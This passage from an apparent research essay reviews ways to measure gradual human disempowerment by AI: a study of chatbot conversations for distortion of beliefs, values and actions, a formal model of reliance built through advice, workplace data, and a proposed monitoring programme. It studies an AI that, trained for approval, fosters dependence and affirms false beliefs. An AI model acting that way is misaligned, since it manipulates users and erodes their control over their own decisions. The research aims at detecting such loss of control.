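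All of these calculations need figures for sensitivity and specificity, which researchers can estimate only from cases in which control was lost. No society has yet gone through gradual disempowerment as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, but workplaces and agencies can supply cases of lost control. That is a good reason to begin with them, even though they are not the main concern.

### Evidence from 1.5 million conversations

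*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of what people hand over to an AI. The researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025, but didn't ask the users how they felt. To protect privacy, they had language models classify the conversations and summarise the patterns. Two of the researchers also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

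They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically theirs, or their actions conflict with their values. They looked for conversations that could lead to each of these:

- *Reality distortion.* The chatbot confirms or encourages a false belief, such as a user's conviction that the government is stalking them.
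- *Value judgement distortion.* The user leaves moral judgements to the chatbot, for example by asking whether a partner is a bad person and accepting the verdict.
- *Action distortion.* The user hands over decisions or actions that depend on their values, for example by sending a break-up message that the chatbot wrote.

Sharma and colleagues rated the potential for each distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. They separately looked for signs that the distortion had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message.

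| Distortion | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
| Value judgement | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Action | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

These rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health or society. It appeared in fewer than 1% of those about software development, which made up some 40% of all use, so a company that monitored only programmers' conversations would miss most of it.

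An interaction can have the potential to disempower someone without harming them. Sharma and colleagues compare this with a visit to a doctor, who controls the patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient knows about their own health. The doctor could disempower the patient, but a good doctor doesn't. Similarly, someone who has a chatbot write a condolence letter and sends it unchanged may mean every word. Researchers usually can't tell from a transcript what the user values or what they did afterwards.

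Sharma and colleagues think their figures for distortion that actually happened are probably too low, because people rarely come back to tell a chatbot that they regret taking its advice. This is reasonable, but classification errors could inflate the figures. If the model wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000, false alarms alone would produce a rate of 0.05%. The published accuracy check doesn't rule this out. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale, a model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

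Sharma and colleagues classified over 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common, rising sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. Part of the increase came from more conversations about personal matters, but the rate also rose within those subjects. Signs of actual distortion rose in the summer and fell again at the end of the period. People who rate conversations are not typical users, and the mix of raters may have changed. As models make fewer basic mistakes, for instance, fewer people may rate conversations about failed spreadsheet formulas, leaving a larger share of personal conversations in the sample. Newer models may also have contributed, but the data can't separate these explanations.

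Users were more likely than average to give a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the distortions. People who felt that a chatbot was taking over their decisions would presumably like it less, though approval isn't the same as felt agency. Approval was also above average when users had actually adopted a false belief, and most of these users went on believing it. Approval was well below average when users had acted against their own values. Some said of messages they had sent that "it wasn't me", which is a clear report of lost authorship.

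That report came after the message had been sent, too late for a warning. However, the study's method could hardly have found earlier reports, because someone who notices in time that a draft doesn't sound like them will change it or not send it, leaving no sign of harm in the conversation. The study shows that some people notice late or not at all, but it doesn't show how many notice early.

### An index of disempowerment by advice

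*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) describes mathematically how reliance could build up when an AI can only give advice. In the opening example, a driver starts asking an assistant for directions. The assistant is usually right, so the driver stops checking, and a year later can't work out the route alone.

In the model, a person follows the AI's advice in a fraction ε of their decisions and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. The fraction changes with each message:

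next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly a message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. If η is 0.01, as in Oberman's worked example, and reliance doesn't fade, the person follows the advice half the time after 69 such messages. Each message raises that rate by at most one percentage point, so there is no obvious moment at which to notice the change.

An AI trained to win approval may have a reason to send such messages, even if they are slightly less useful, because people who rely on it rate its later answers more highly. This is worthwhile for the AI only if the relationship lasts long enough. In Oberman's example, sending them is never worthwhile in sessions of 15 rounds but becomes worthwhile at 16.

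Oberman then defines an index of how much the person has lost:

disempowerment = displacement + channel loss − benevolence credit

*Displacement* is how much the person's situation has worsened, judged by what they could now achieve without the AI. *Channel loss* is how much less they could be sure of achieving if the AI's advice became as harmful as possible and they kept following it as often as they do now. The *benevolence credit* is how much better they do because the real advice is less harmful than this worst case.

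In an example with invented numbers, a person could at first achieve 100 on their own. After their situation changes, they could achieve only 90 on their own, or 60 with the worst possible advice.

| | Decent advice, result of 85 | Excellent advice, result of 110 |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | 10 | 10 |
| Channel loss | 30 | 30 |
| Benevolence credit | 25 | 50 |
| Disempowerment | 15 | −10 |

When the AI's advice is excellent, the index is negative because the person is better off than they were without the AI. But they are just as exposed if the advice changes, perhaps after an update or a sale of the company, so channel loss is more useful than the total for early warning. Whether channel loss counts as a loss at all is a philosophical question. Oberman follows a republican idea of freedom, on which a person lacks freedom if someone else *could* override them at will, even if nobody does.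 Someone who cares only about results would see no problem if the total is negative.

Oberman assumes that people don't feel this growing reliance as a loss. The model has no variable for feelings, and the paper includes no data from people. The model also leaves out skills that fade with disuse and people who use advice to form a different plan of their own. But researchers could measure the model's main quantity by randomly varying the advice people receive, as Holbrook's drone mission did with the robot's advice.

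### What people still do

Records of how people work with AI have an advantage over ratings because they don't depend on anybody noticing a loss. But similar-sounding measures can give very different impressions. Three quarters of Google's new code comes from AI. According to an October 2026 Decrypt article, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer or contribute. The figures cover different groups of programmers, and the first measures who writes the code, while the second measures whether a person has a part in the change. Taken alone, the first may suggest that programmers have lost most of their influence over the code.

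Whether the work needs a person is closer to a measure of influence, but that person's part could be anything from designing the program to correcting one line. A fall from 88% to 60% would show that programmers had become less necessary. If their part shrank from design to approval while the figure stayed at 88%, the figure would not show the change.

Another measure is how much AI can finish alone. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks for running AI models. This measures which tasks people *could* stop doing, so it may give earlier warning than a count of tasks they have already stopped doing. It doesn't show who chooses the tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also covers how researchers allocate their time and what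 they think about using AI, so at least one company already collects opinions as well as records of work.

For AI that gives recommendations, the simplest record is the *override rate*, the share of recommendations that people reject. A low rate is ambiguous. Suppose that two loan offices each reject 2% of recommendations. In the first, the AI is wrong 2% of the time and the staff catch every mistake. In the second, it is wrong 10% of the time and the staff reject cases more or less at random, so they miss nearly all of the mistakes. To tell these offices apart, researchers need cases where they know the right answer:

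discrimination = share of wrong recommendations rejected − share of sound recommendations rejected

The first office scores 100 percentage points and the second zero. In Shaw and Nave's first puzzle experiment, people who consulted the chatbot departed from 20.2% of its wrong answers and 7.3% of its right ones, a difference of about 13 points.

Discrimination also has a limit, because people can be excellent at catching errors in a policy they had no part in choosing. The crane operators could stop every faulty lift and still have no influence over how the port is run.

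### Pairing the feeling with a test

A monitoring programme could combine ratings of felt control with tests of actual control. Researchers might recruit 200 workplaces, such as benefit offices, hospitals and newsrooms, shortly before each adopts an AI system, and follow them for three years. Where employers agreed, a lottery would decide which workplaces got the system first, so that the others could serve as a comparison until they got it too.

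Every six months, staff would answer questions about particular recent decisions: whether the choice was theirs, whether they could have changed it, and whether they could have done the task without AI. They would also rate a few fixed cases, to help detect changing standards. In the same weeks, researchers would test the staff's control:

- *Planted errors.* The AI makes some wrong recommendations in practice cases that affect nobody, and researchers calculate how well staff discriminate.
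- *Changed instructions.* Managers order a change of policy, such as giving more weight to an applicant's recent income, and researchers check whether decisions change as ordered.
- *Work without AI.* Staff handle a sample of cases on their own, and researchers compare the quality with earlier rounds.

Researchers would also estimate how much the organisation still depends on people, for example by working out how long it could operate if the staff stopped work. Without this measure, the programme would miss what happened at the port.

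Each combination of results calls for a different response:

| | Tested control holds | Tested control falls |
|---|---|---|
| **Felt agency holds** | Keep monitoring | Act on the test, because staff are unlikely to raise the alarm |
| **Felt agency falls** | Ask whether staff delegated willingly, and look for other causes | Act, and ask staff which decisions they have lost |

Ratings would still have to prove useful as a *leading* indicator, since the tests already show how much control staff have now. Researchers could check this with a regression:

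control in six months = a + b × control now + c × felt agency now + error

If c is clearly above zero, then of two workplaces with equal control today, the one with lower felt agency tends to have less control six months later. The ratings would then give a warning that the tests alone would not.

If 5% of the workplaces lost control each year, the programme would observe about 30 losses. If ratings had fallen beforehand in 24 of them, sensitivity would be 80%, with a 95% interval from about 63% to 90%, which is precise enough to be useful. But if ratings had fallen beforehand in only six of the 30, and also in 20% of the workplaces that kept control, a fall would not help predict loss of control, and researchers should stop treating felt agency as a warning. The same applies if ratings fell reliably but only after control was lost.

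The whole programme, including the tests, would be discredited if staff kept catching planted errors, changing policies and working well without AI while their organisations became able to run without them. Monitoring control inside workplaces would then give no warning of the loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe, whatever the staff felt.
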